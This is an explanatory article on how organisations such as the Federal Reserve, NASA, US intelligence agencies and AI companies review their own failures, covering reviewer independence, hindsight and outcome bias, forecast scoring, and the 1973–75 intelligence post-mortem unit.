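# Internal post-failure review bodies in high-risk organisations and AI companies

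## What is an internal post-failure review body?

An internal post-failure review body is a unit or panel that an organisation sets up to re-examine its own assessments and decisions after something has gone badly wrong. Intelligence agencies, space agencies, regulators and hospitals have used such bodies for decades, and AI companies have begun to. The arrangement is awkward because the organisation that made the mistake also decides who investigates it, what they may read and who sees the result.

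The US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, has given two different accounts of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023. Three days after the failure, *Federal Reserve promises a 'careful and thorough' review* (Sweet, Rugaber and colleagues, 2023) reported that the Fed would review its own supervision. Fed staff then wrote a 114-page account under Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision. His successor, Michelle Bowman, has long objected to that account, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, and she commissioned another review from an outside firm, Starling. She announced its first results in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). According to these, the 2018 changes to bank rules did not cause the supervisors' delays, whereas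 the earlier review had counted looser rules among the causes of the failure. Bowman had voted for looser rules as a Fed governor, a point that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Nobody can weigh the two accounts without knowing how each review came about.

An assessment is a recorded judgement about a risk or an expected event on which a decision relied, such as an examiner's rating of a bank or a forecast that no war will come. The line unit is the part of the organisation that made the assessment or ran the operation. A review body later examines both the assessment and the line unit, and its written report is called a post-mortem. The body is internal if the organisation creates it, sets its terms and receives its report. Whether the organisation employs the reviewers matters less. Starling's review is a third-party review because its staff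 do not work for the Fed, but the Fed hired the firm and had not released the full report when Bowman announced the findings, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

### What it is easily confused with

An outside commission takes its authority from someone above the organisation. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, the Agranat Commission investigated the country's preparedness and issued *The Partial Report of the Israeli Commission of Inquiry* (1974) the following April. The intelligence services under investigation had no power to narrow the commission's questions or cancel its inquiry.

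An inspector general usually looks for waste and misconduct. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, wanted post-mortem reviewers to avoid that work entirely. He had carried much of the responsibility for the US intelligence community's post-mortem unit and knew that staff feared it. A directive at NASA's Goddard centre similarly forbade using a safety investigation to justify discipline (NASA, 2003). In practice, the two roles overlap a little. The Fed's inspector general also reviewed Silicon Valley Bank, because a statute required an explanation of the loss to the deposit insurance fund, and that task is closer to a post-mortem than to a search for wrongdoing.

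Internal audit checks whether accounts and controls follow the rules, usually on a schedule, whether or not anything has failed. The heads of evaluation at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and five other lenders treat it as separate from evaluation in the Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions' Central Evaluation Departments* (2010). Under those standards, an evaluation department must submit to audit.

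A red team works earlier than a review body, challenging an assessment before the event, while there is still time to change it. A post-mortem may recommend one, and the US post-mortem on the 1973 war proposed a systematic way to present the views of "devil's advocates". Emergency response begins while the failure is still unfolding. Responders contain the damage, and what they preserve or wipe determines much of what reviewers can later read. NASA trains its investigators to keep emergency response separate from investigation.

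### How a review proceeds, and who can bend it

Before a review can begin, someone has to decide that the failure deserves one. NASA classifies mishaps and close calls by dollar loss, injury and visibility, and for each class it specifies the type of investigation, who appoints the investigators and who endorses the report (NASA, 2017). Whoever estimates the loss can still understate it. Where no such rule exists, leaders can prevent a review by not asking for one. Nobody called for a review after the coup in Portugal, one of several events of 1974 and 1975 that, according to Shryock, merited a proper post-mortem and never got one. AI companies have similar latitude because the EU's incident-reporting regime does not require an independent external investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

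The charter sets the questions, the deadline and the powers. It may be just a letter, like the one NASA (1970) used to set up the Apollo 13 Review Board. In October 1973 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, commissioned a review of the agencies' work on the Arab-Israeli war. In his memo, reproduced in CIA's *Post Mortem on Arab-Israeli Conflict* (1973), he asked the reviewers to examine what the agencies did before the fighting and how well they served their readers during it. Within a day the CIA's director of current intelligence, who counted himself among those responsible for the failure, was trying to narrow the review. In a memo included in CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973), he wrote that performance since the outbreak had "obviously" been excellent and so needed little attention. A short deadline can narrow a charter as much as its wording does. On its page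 for the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve now describes its first review as expedited and limited in scope, though that description comes from the people who replaced that review.

The appointing official has the most discretion in choosing the team. The same CIA manager complained that amateurs would be judging professionals. He wanted officers who had worked on the problem to run the study, first inside the CIA and only afterwards with the other agencies, because they understood the subject and the agencies would be more likely to accept their verdict. His argument has some merit, since a report that the line unit despises may change very little. But it would mean that people with a record to defend write the report. Shryock's rule was that many of the reviewers should have been successful analysts and some should know the topic, but nobody on the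 team should have worked on the material under review or represent one agency. NASA's boards also include a non-voting member who makes sure that the others follow the procedure.

The team then collects the record. Shryock wanted it to read every relevant published item and most of the raw reporting, interview the people involved as well as their supervisors and readers, and double-check whatever it heard. Machine records also need checking. One of his teams dated three urgent cables by their printed time stamps, then discovered largely by luck that a power shutdown had made the stamps wrong by about half an hour. For incidents with AI systems, the nonprofit evaluator METR proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.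 The line unit holds most of this material and can be slow or selective in handing it over, and people who have left can stay silent. Warren, citing Politico, wrote that Starling had asked for more time partly because its investigators struggled to speak with former officials and obtain documents.

Reconstruction means working out what people knew at each date. In October 1973 the US review staff reserved a room and planned to cover its walls with a timeline of events, showing when the agencies perceived each one and what judgement or action followed. The gaps between those dates show whether a warning arrived in time for anyone to act on it. They also offer some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. The protection is partial because someone has to choose what to include. The officer who described the plan attached a first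 list of warning signs, but cautioned that it held only the signs pointing to war and admitted that the signs that had reassured the analysts were harder to list.

Anyone who must approve the draft findings can remove true statements from them. Colby and his deputy reviewed the 1973 post-mortem before it went out. The Evaluation Cooperation Group lets managers comment on a draft, so they can correct errors, but does not require their approval. NASA prescribes a format that separates findings, causes, observations and recommendations, so readers can tell the evidence from the advice.

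Shryock thought that isolating a problem was much easier than proposing a workable remedy, and that proposing a remedy was easier than carrying it out. Reviewers can weaken their own recommendations by asking only for what managers will readily accept. The CIA's *Post Mortem Phase II* (1973) was planned as a series of separate reports, each giving the agencies specific steps to address one defined problem.

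Follow-up is the step most easily neglected without anyone noticing. Organisations commonly track recommendation closure, the formal record that a recommendation has been carried out, but closure does not show that the recommendation worked. A line unit that certifies its own closures can complete the paperwork without fixing the problem. The Evaluation Cooperation Group therefore makes the evaluators responsible for telling the board what managers did about each recommendation and whether this fixed the problem.

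### Six kinds of independence

A review body can be independent of its organisation in some respects but not others, so the word "independent" is not very informative on its own. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations* (2014) lists dozens of indicators. Most of them concern one of six things, each of which can be tested with a simple yes-or-no question, where a yes counts towards independence.

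- Reporting line: does the body answer to someone outside the management whose assessments it reviews?
- Funding: would its budget survive a report that those managers hate?
- Staffing: does someone other than those managers choose its people, and did all of them stay clear of the work under review?
- Access to records and people: can it read any relevant file and interview any employee without those managers' permission?
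- Choice of subjects: can it open a review that nobody at the top requested?
- Control over publication: can it release its findings without anyone's clearance?

Evaluators disagree about how strict the reporting test should be. The World Bank checklist accepts a unit that reports to the head or deputy head of the organisation. *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance*, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, is stricter and says that evaluators at international lenders must not report to the head. The stricter test seems right for post-failure work, since the head's own decisions are often part of the record after a large failure. It would disqualify the US unit of the 1970s, which worked for Colby. That unit would also do poorly on a test of whether it chose its own subjects, since the director requested five of its seven post-mortems.

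The Evaluation Cooperation Group wants an institution's governing board to approve the evaluation budget and appoint the head of evaluation. The head may not take another staff job in the institution afterwards, which removes a reason to please people who might later hire them. AI companies give their outside evaluators less independence than this. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture to act as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with agreed access. OpenAI will select which of its staff the outside evaluators at Apollo Research may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

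Lack of access to files is probably a more serious weakness than an insecure budget, because determined reviewers can still write an honest report on an insecure budget but cannot make up for files they never saw. Using outside staff does not guarantee independence. Starling's reviewers come from outside the Fed, yet Warren questions their independence because Randal Quarles, who led the deregulation as vice chair, also chaired a recent Starling report on bank supervision. Reviewers should also not be isolated from the organisation they review. The Evaluation Cooperation Group warns against confusing independence with isolation, and it lets ordinary evaluation staff rotate into and out of operating departments, provided that they never evaluate work they were once responsible for.

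### Standing units and one-off panels

A standing unit is a permanent review body. A panel forms for one failure and then disperses.

| | Standing unit | One-off panel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Exists before the failure | Needs an appointment and a charter first |
| Subjects | Can compare several failures | Studies the one in its charter |
| People | Build up skill in reviewing, but may want their next job in a line unit | Bring fresh specialist knowledge, then return to their own posts |
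| Follow-up | Can check later whether a remedy worked | Has usually disbanded by then |
| Weak point | Needs a sponsor's support year after year | Depends heavily on whoever picks the members |

Shryock's unit was a standing body. It had official sponsorship, a place outside the line units and a continuing duty to write post-mortems, but the programme lasted only about two years, partly because its main sponsors left. The Apollo 13 Review Board was a panel. NASA now combines the two forms to some extent. It has permanent rules and trained members but investigates each mishap separately, so a new board does not have to invent its procedure while everyone is upset.

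### Why organisations create them

Organisations say they conduct these reviews to learn from failures. NASA says its mishap investigations are meant to find the cause and prevent a recurrence, and the Fed insists that its new review is not about assigning blame. Shryock made a fuller argument for reviewing intelligence work internally. He argued that policymakers may not know which questions to ask and may want to blame analysts for a failed policy, while line units that review themselves tend to shift blame or deny that there was a problem. He thought knowledgeable people with no stake in the verdict could do better than either group. However, Shryock was defending his own programme, and it is hard to find people inside one organisation who know the work well and have no stake in the verdict.

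Criticism is often the more urgent reason for a review. Bowman was already asking for an outside review in 2023, which she admitted was not the Fed's usual practice, because its internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions" (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response*, 2023). In October 1973 the general in charge of the US review staff reminded Colby that they had promised a National Security Council committee a study of this sort. He added that they need not be defensive, because Henry Kissinger, a leading critic, was giving the agencies high marks for their work in the crisis.

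A review can also forestall an outside inquiry. In August 1975, while a House committee was investigating the intelligence agencies, Colby ordered a post-mortem on Cambodia's seizure of the American merchant ship Mayaguez. He indicated that he wanted Congress and the White House to see the agencies examine themselves candidly. Shryock suspected that Colby also hoped to head off harsher criticism from the committee.

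These motives can conflict over who should read the report. Staff are likely to talk more freely if only colleagues will read what they say, and Shryock thought most post-mortems should be written mainly for the intelligence community itself. But critics have little reason to believe a report they cannot read.

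## How can a reviewer tell a bad judgement from bad luck?

If an office gives an event a 10% chance and the event happens, the assessment may still have been good, even though critics will say it was wrong. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A reviewer has to work out how far the failure counts against the people who made the assessment, which is usually less than it seems just after a disaster.

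### What a single failure can show

The reviewer needs to compare the office's estimate with a rival hypothesis. One example is that the office understates risks of this kind, and events it puts at 10% happen 40% of the time. Before the failure, the reviewer gives this hypothesis a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The failure was four times as likely under the rival hypothesis (40% against 10%). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the failure therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The reviewer should now be more suspicious but still think the office's estimate was probably right. A second, independent failure multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%, which makes the rival hypothesis more likely than not.

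The second failure has to be independent of the first. If an office had put an Egyptian attack on Israel at 10% in October 1973 and a Syrian attack at 10% as well, both forecasts would have failed together for much the same reason, and a reviewer should count them as little more than one failure. A single failure can still be strong evidence against the office's judgement if the office claimed to be nearly certain. If it had put the event at 1 in 1,000 while the rival hypothesis implied 1 in 10, one failure would have multiplied the odds of the rival hypothesis by a hundred and raised its probability to 92%.

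### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer can judge what was likely beforehand, and people who know the outcome are bad at that. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students read accounts of obscure historical episodes, such as the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. According to GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, five groups estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four of the groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, and the fifth was the control.

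Telling people an outcome made them rate it as more likely, even when it had not happened, and changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. Most did not notice the effect, so they overestimated both what they would have known without being told and what other people had known. The change in which facts seem relevant is probably the more serious problem for a review body, because it affects which documents reviewers put on their timeline.

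Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study, reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be separate studies. The effect has support well beyond this one design. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers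 that discuss it, in settings that include medical diagnosis and terrorist attacks. It seems safe to treat the bias as real, but its size is uncertain.

Hindsight bias also takes several forms. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the result, the opposite of the usual pattern. But when they recalled their own earlier expectations, their answers moved towards what had happened. An analyst can therefore sincerely tell an interviewer that nobody could have foreseen a failure and still misremember what he himself had expected.

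Reviewers may be able to correct for hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.9%. When the researchers then told them to judge as if they did not know it, the average fell to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. This is encouraging, but lowering a number on request is easier than recovering how the evidence looked at the time, and a correction that is right on average can still be wrong in the case under review.

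Outcome bias would remain even if reviewers estimated the earlier odds perfectly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for it by telling people the odds. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's heart pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all such pairs of outcomes, the average gap was 0.70. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, although those seven had shown the bias too.

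Their fifth experiment is more troubling because the bias favoured the worse decision. A class of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card won each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, and made less sense after a red one. Yet when both cards were red, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

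This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. It was still 0.64 among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so a review body cannot assume that its members agree from the start to disregard them. The replication used only one scenario, which may have been an unusually strong one. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced the bias by drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking for a verdict. Baron and Hershey thought that knowing about the bias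 does not remove it.

They thought reviewers could sometimes take outcomes into account. If a reviewer does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. This reason for considering the outcome weakens as the record improves, because the outcome adds little to what a reviewer with the whole file already knows about the decision.

### Why failures alone mislead

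A review body that studies only failures has another problem, even if its reviewers are unbiased. The arithmetic above assumed that the reviewer picked the forecast before knowing how it would end, but in practice the failure triggers the review. An office that issues twenty independent 10% forecasts has an 88% chance of at least one failure even if all its numbers are right, so the fact that one failure reached the reviewer is almost no evidence of bad judgement.

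A reviewer also needs the forecasts that nobody reviews because the event did not happen. Each time an event forecast at 10% does not happen, the odds of the rival hypothesis fall by a third, because that outcome has a 60% chance under the rival hypothesis and a 90% chance under the office's forecast. The rival hypothesis has a 64% probability if the reviewer counts only two failures, but about 0.1% if those were the only failures among twenty such forecasts, which matches the forecast rate of 10%.

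The same gap affects reviewers' conclusions about working habits. Suppose a unit finds that analysts had dismissed a warning in eight of ten failures. If analysts also dismissed warnings in eight of ten cases where nothing went wrong, the habit does not distinguish the failures from the rest, and stopping it might only produce more false alarms. The office may well do better the following year even without reform, because unusually bad runs tend to be followed by ordinary ones. Organisations rarely collect the comparison cases. Baron and Hershey remarked that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well, and Shryock's unit studied only one success.

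### Scoring every forecast

The alternative is to score all the forecasts. The best example comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports from March 2005 to December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts had attached numbers to most of their forecasts, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but these appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the unit then established what had happened. The study began with 3,881 judgements and kept 1,514 after excluding explanations, conditional forecasts, and forecasts without a number or a clear outcome, among others.

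The analysts did well. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of even odds. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. The score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the events − discrimination + calibration error

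0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, uncertainty, depends only on how often the events happened. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the average frequency, would have scored 0.240. Discrimination, which measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from events that did not, removed 76% of that uncertainty. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies, and the typical gap was about 13 percentage points.

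Most of that gap came from underconfidence. The analysts were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes showed that the unit could have reduced the typical gap to under 5 points by moving its probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. They cautioned other organisations against copying the adjustment without studying their own forecasts. The same adjustment also turns 10% into zero, so an office that warns about disasters could not safely adopt it, even though it improves the average.

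Examining failures one at a time would not have revealed this pattern. After a surprise, reviewers naturally tell analysts to be less confident, which would have made this unit's forecasts worse. Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, fear that blanket warnings against overconfidence do the same and leave decision makers with vaguer assessments. Other forecasters do need to be less confident. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, trial leaders gave their trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. A review body cannot know which advice its staff need without scoring their forecasts.

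A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether the Canadian analysts were accurate because their questions were easy, and the results did not support that explanation. Of the 3,622 forecasts in the study, the researchers could code 2,013. The analysts had used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. Even so, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest several reasons, including analysts' dislike of numbers and some worry about what a scorecard would show.

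Scoring forecasts is least reliable for rare disasters, which are the subject of most post-failure reviews. If an office puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, there is still a 37% chance that a hundred such forecasts will pass without an accident, and the office's score would then look excellent. Scores also leave out any event that nobody thought to forecast, so a post-mortem may be the only way to learn why nobody considered it.

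### Near misses

Scores can also hide a near miss, because a forecast that nothing would happen gets a perfect score even when luck prevented a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn little from such events because they see them as successes. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

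Surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is small, but it is a mistake to treat a narrow escape like an uneventful day. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. They found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. NASA's rules encourage investigators to see near misses as disasters that almost happened, by classifying close calls together with mishaps. Near misses are also the most obvious source of further cases for a review body with few disasters to study.

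### Judging the reasoning

Even if reviewers cannot establish whether 10% was accurate, they can examine how the analysts arrived at it, including whether they read the reports they had and whether anyone considered an explanation other than the favoured one. Whatever the outcome, an analyst who ignored a contradictory cable judged badly, and one who weighed all the available evidence may have judged well. Post-mortems can therefore be useful even though a single outcome is weak evidence. This fits Baron and Hershey's suggestion to reanalyse bad outcomes from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time.

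Verdicts on reasoning can also be unreliable. Reviewers who know the ending will find the ignored cable more important than it looked among hundreds of others, and reviewers often disagree with one another. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research by Marcoci and colleagues on whether people can reliably apply the US intelligence community's standards for good analysis. They found that dependable ratings required a group of at least three raters. A review body could therefore have several people rate each file separately. It could also mix files from failures with files from successes and remove the endings. Hiding the ending is impossible for a famous war, but it could work for an office's everyday assessments. The review body would then need to check the ratings against the scores, because reasoning that impresses reviewers may not produce accurate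 forecasts.

All of this requires records from before the event, and words alone record odds poorly. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a military estimate put the chance of success at 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. A reviewer who had only the written advice could not tell whether the chiefs had misjudged the odds or described them badly.

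A usable record gives a numerical probability, a deadline and a description of the event precise enough for a stranger to decide whether it happened. The Canadian analysts' descriptions were often too imprecise for this, and about 20% of their numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. The record should also show what evidence the analysts had at the time, which alternatives they rejected and why, who disagreed, and what decision relied on the assessment. Any later edits should leave a trace. The office has to keep such records for all its assessments, since it cannot know in advance which ones will fail. Without them, reviewers must rely on interviews with people whose memories of what they expected have already shifted towards what happened.

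## What did the US intelligence post-mortem unit of 1973–1975 achieve?

The unit that wrote the US post-mortem on the October 1973 war became known as the Product Review Division. It produced seven post-mortems in about two years. They improved the way agencies passed warnings to each other and to the White House, but did little about the assumptions that had misled analysts in the worst cases. Most of what is known about the division comes from its chief, Shryock, who called the programme "a success, or at least not a failure". He was judging his own work, which he would not have let his reviewers do, and he wrote largely from memory and press reports because he no longer had access to the post-mortems.

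Some of his account can be checked against declassified papers. Marchio's history of the division, in *Review of National Intelligence*, draws on many of them. Marchio is not neutral either, since he had worked in the modern office that evaluates US intelligence analysis, and he suggested reviving one of the division's publications.

### The reviews that came before

For years the offices that wrote intelligence reports had occasionally reviewed their own work, almost always because a senior official or military officer demanded to know what had gone wrong. Those officials and officers often dismissed the reviews as self-serving. In the early 1970s a subcommittee of the National Security Council's intelligence committee, which represented the officials who used intelligence, tried running reviews itself. The best known covered the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. According to Shryock,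 policymakers and intelligence officials both largely ignored the subcommittee's reviews, which had no official status. Some intelligence officers also suspected that the one on the 1971 war was meant to shift blame for US policy onto them.

The CIA's director of current intelligence, who complained in October 1973 about amateurs judging professionals, remembered the reviews more favourably. In a memo released by the CIA, he held up "the Marshall post-mortems" as a better model. He apparently meant the same series, since Andrew Marshall was the member of Henry Kissinger's staff who followed these studies. The director said that officers who had been directly involved had written truthful and introspective reviews. Both men may be right, since the reviews could have been honest and still had no effect.

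### A division without a charter

President Nixon was unhappy with the intelligence he received, and in November 1971 he ordered the agencies to improve it. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and loosely coordinated the other agencies, responded by creating a small Product Review Group. The group's parent staff at first had only CIA employees, which limited the staff's access to the other agencies, according to *The Recent Past, 1971-1975*. The group apparently grew into the Product Review Division early in 1974, shortly after the first post-mortem came out. Ten of the division's 13 people each followed a region or topic.

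Shryock thought the programme differed from earlier reviews because it was permanent, was separate from the line units, barred reviewers who had worked on the case, and had official backing. That backing came from Colby, who had become director in September 1973, and from the United States Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the agencies sat.

Nobody ever approved a charter for the division, which weakened its official backing and left its authority dependent on Colby and his deputy. The division's deputy chief asked for a charter in May 1974. He wrote that the reviewers were about as welcome in some quarters as "tax collectors", and that other officials commonly thought they searched "without warrants". Marchio takes the missing charter as a sign of how strongly the agencies opposed the division.

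### The seven reports

| Subject | Finished | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Arab-Israeli war of 1973 | December 1973 | Analysts had many signs of an attack but predicted that there would be no war |
| Coup in Chile | December 1973 | Analysts covered the turmoil well but gave no real warning of a coup |
| India's nuclear test | July 1974 | Agencies lost interest after correctly estimating that India could test a device |
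| Israeli campaign in the 1973 war | About December 1974 | A sequel to the first report, on the coverage of one campaign |
| Cyprus crisis | January 1975 | Analysts misjudged the Greek leader's intentions |
| Egyptian military capabilities | 1975 | Confidential; the report went only to the head of the agency concerned |
| Seizure of the Mayaguez | August 1975 | No agency foresaw the seizure, and officials told the president late |

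The Indian case is unusual because the analysts' forecast was right. About a year and a half before India's nuclear test, they had concluded that the country could explode a nuclear device at almost any time. Reports on the subject then nearly stopped, and in the last months before the test the agencies' publications did not mention the possibility. The reviewers asked whether the agencies had relaxed because they felt they had done their duty, but could answer only "perhaps".

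### The October 1973 war

The investigators read all the relevant intelligence that the agencies had published between May and early October 1973, from daily items to formal estimates. They also went through thousands of individual reports from the State Department, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They interviewed scores of intelligence officers and their readers, arranged the material by date and wrote preliminary reports, which they combined into one paper.

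The unit found that analysts had received plenty of evidence that an attack was imminent. Yet the offices responsible for analysis had issued nothing resembling a warning, and their main conclusions were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Shryock had to take these words from newspapers, but he quoted them accurately. The report was declassified in 2009, and Penney quotes the same verdict in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. The analysts seem to have accepted the verdict, since New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that those responsible were still troubled by their mistakes nearly 40 years later.

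The analysts had reasoned that Egypt and Syria would not attack because their leaders were rational and could see that an attack would end in a disastrous defeat. Anyone who accepted this argument could explain away the military signs of an attack. An officer on the review staff noted in October 1973 that analysts had seen Egypt's activity in late September as "carbon copies" of earlier exercises. Previous false alarms had also made them more sceptical of warnings, and the Israelis, who had more at stake, did not expect an attack either.

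The argument fails because a leader may rationally start a war he expects to lose if fighting it will improve his political position. The State Department's intelligence bureau recognised this in the spring of 1973, when it wrote that the Arabs would probably attack in the autumn, mainly for political reasons, if certain conditions arose. Those conditions did arise over the summer. The reviewers devoted a section of their report to how the agencies had lost this insight, but Shryock admitted that they never found a fully satisfactory explanation. Kissinger later blamed culture, saying that Western analysts could not understand why Arabs would start an unwinnable war to restore their self-respect. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* disputes this explanation. The bureau's memo also counts against it, because it shows that some American analysts had understood the motive.

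Kissinger called the report "outstanding", and members of the Intelligence Board praised its candour. But only one of its recommendations, to present the views of devil's advocates, directly addressed its main finding about the analysts' preconceptions. Most concerned communication between agencies, crisis alerts, the volume of paper reaching analysts and the division of the budget. In May 1974 the division also proposed building systematic challenges into the writing of estimates, but it did so in the charter that nobody approved.

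### Cyprus and the analysts' objections

Seven months after the report on the 1973 war, analysts made a similar mistake. Dimitrios Ioannidis, who had become Greece's strongman in late 1973, was interested in uniting Cyprus with Greece, and American analysts had warned that this could cause trouble with Turkey. In early July 1974, however, they suggested there was no immediate danger, partly because an "untested source" had reported that Ioannidis would not move soon. In mid-July, the Greek government sponsored a coup on Cyprus, and Turkey invaded within a week.

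The reviewers concluded that the analysts had misjudged Ioannidis. They thought a dispute over the Aegean seabed might have distracted the analysts, or the analysts might again have assumed that a rational leader would not take such a risk. If they had made that assumption again, a widely read and much praised post-mortem had not stopped them from doing so. The reviewers also praised the earlier reporting on Cyprus and thought the agencies had correctly judged the chance of Soviet intervention.

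The report caused a stir, perhaps partly because the agencies had been told to expect something else. In an August 1974 notice, CIA's *Forthcoming Intelligence Community Staff Post-Mortem Study of the Role of Intelligence* (1974), Colby's deputy told them that the study would concentrate on procedures and communications, and that neither Colby nor the readers of intelligence had found the agencies' performance inadequate. Shryock, however, remembered that the coup had surprised Colby, who wanted to know whether the agencies had missed another one. Whatever Colby intended, the agencies had agreed to help with a study of procedures but received a verdict on their judgement.

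One official complained of factual errors, and Shryock conceded that the complaint was partly right. Other critics said that the reviewers had the advantage of hindsight. Shryock agreed, saying that a post-mortem is by definition written afterwards, but his reply did not address hindsight bias.

One of the National Intelligence Officers, the senior specialists who managed estimates for a region or topic, raised a more serious objection. He thought the reviewers had misunderstood what estimates can do and had blamed analysts for failing to predict the coup. Shryock replied that nobody had expected them to predict the date. The reviewers had faulted the analysts for implying in July that there would probably be no coup soon, after warning of trouble in June. Shryock argued that if the June warning was right, the analysts should have repeated it in July.

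But this follows only if nothing relevant had changed. The analysts had a new report that suggested the opposite, and even though its source was untested, it might have justified a somewhat lower estimate. Since they had only implied their July estimate, nobody could say how far they had lowered it or whether they had lowered it too far.

### The Mayaguez

Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez and its crew of 39 on 12 May 1975. (Shryock's article wrongly gives the date as 14 May 1976.) The staff's early findings have survived and show how the review developed.

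In the ten days before the seizure, Cambodian forces had fired on or detained about 17 vessels in at least five incidents, according to a staff memo in Colby's *The Rescue of the SS Mayaguez and Its Crew* (1975). The South Korean government had warned its own ships, and American monitors had picked up a broadcast about it, but no US agency raised the alarm. The office that issued notices to American ships had no direct link to the intelligence agencies, and intelligence officers did not know which offices in the State and Defense Departments helped prepare the notices.

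Colby's staff defended the analysts in CIA's *National Crisis Machinery* (1975), a draft for President Ford, writing that the pattern had been much less clear at the time, partly because the Cambodians seemed to be pursuing Vietnamese refugees. Shryock sympathised with analysts who had just watched Cambodia and South Vietnam fall, but he still faulted them because South Korea had given a warning. That seems fair, because the warning is evidence that someone else had recognised the danger before the seizure.

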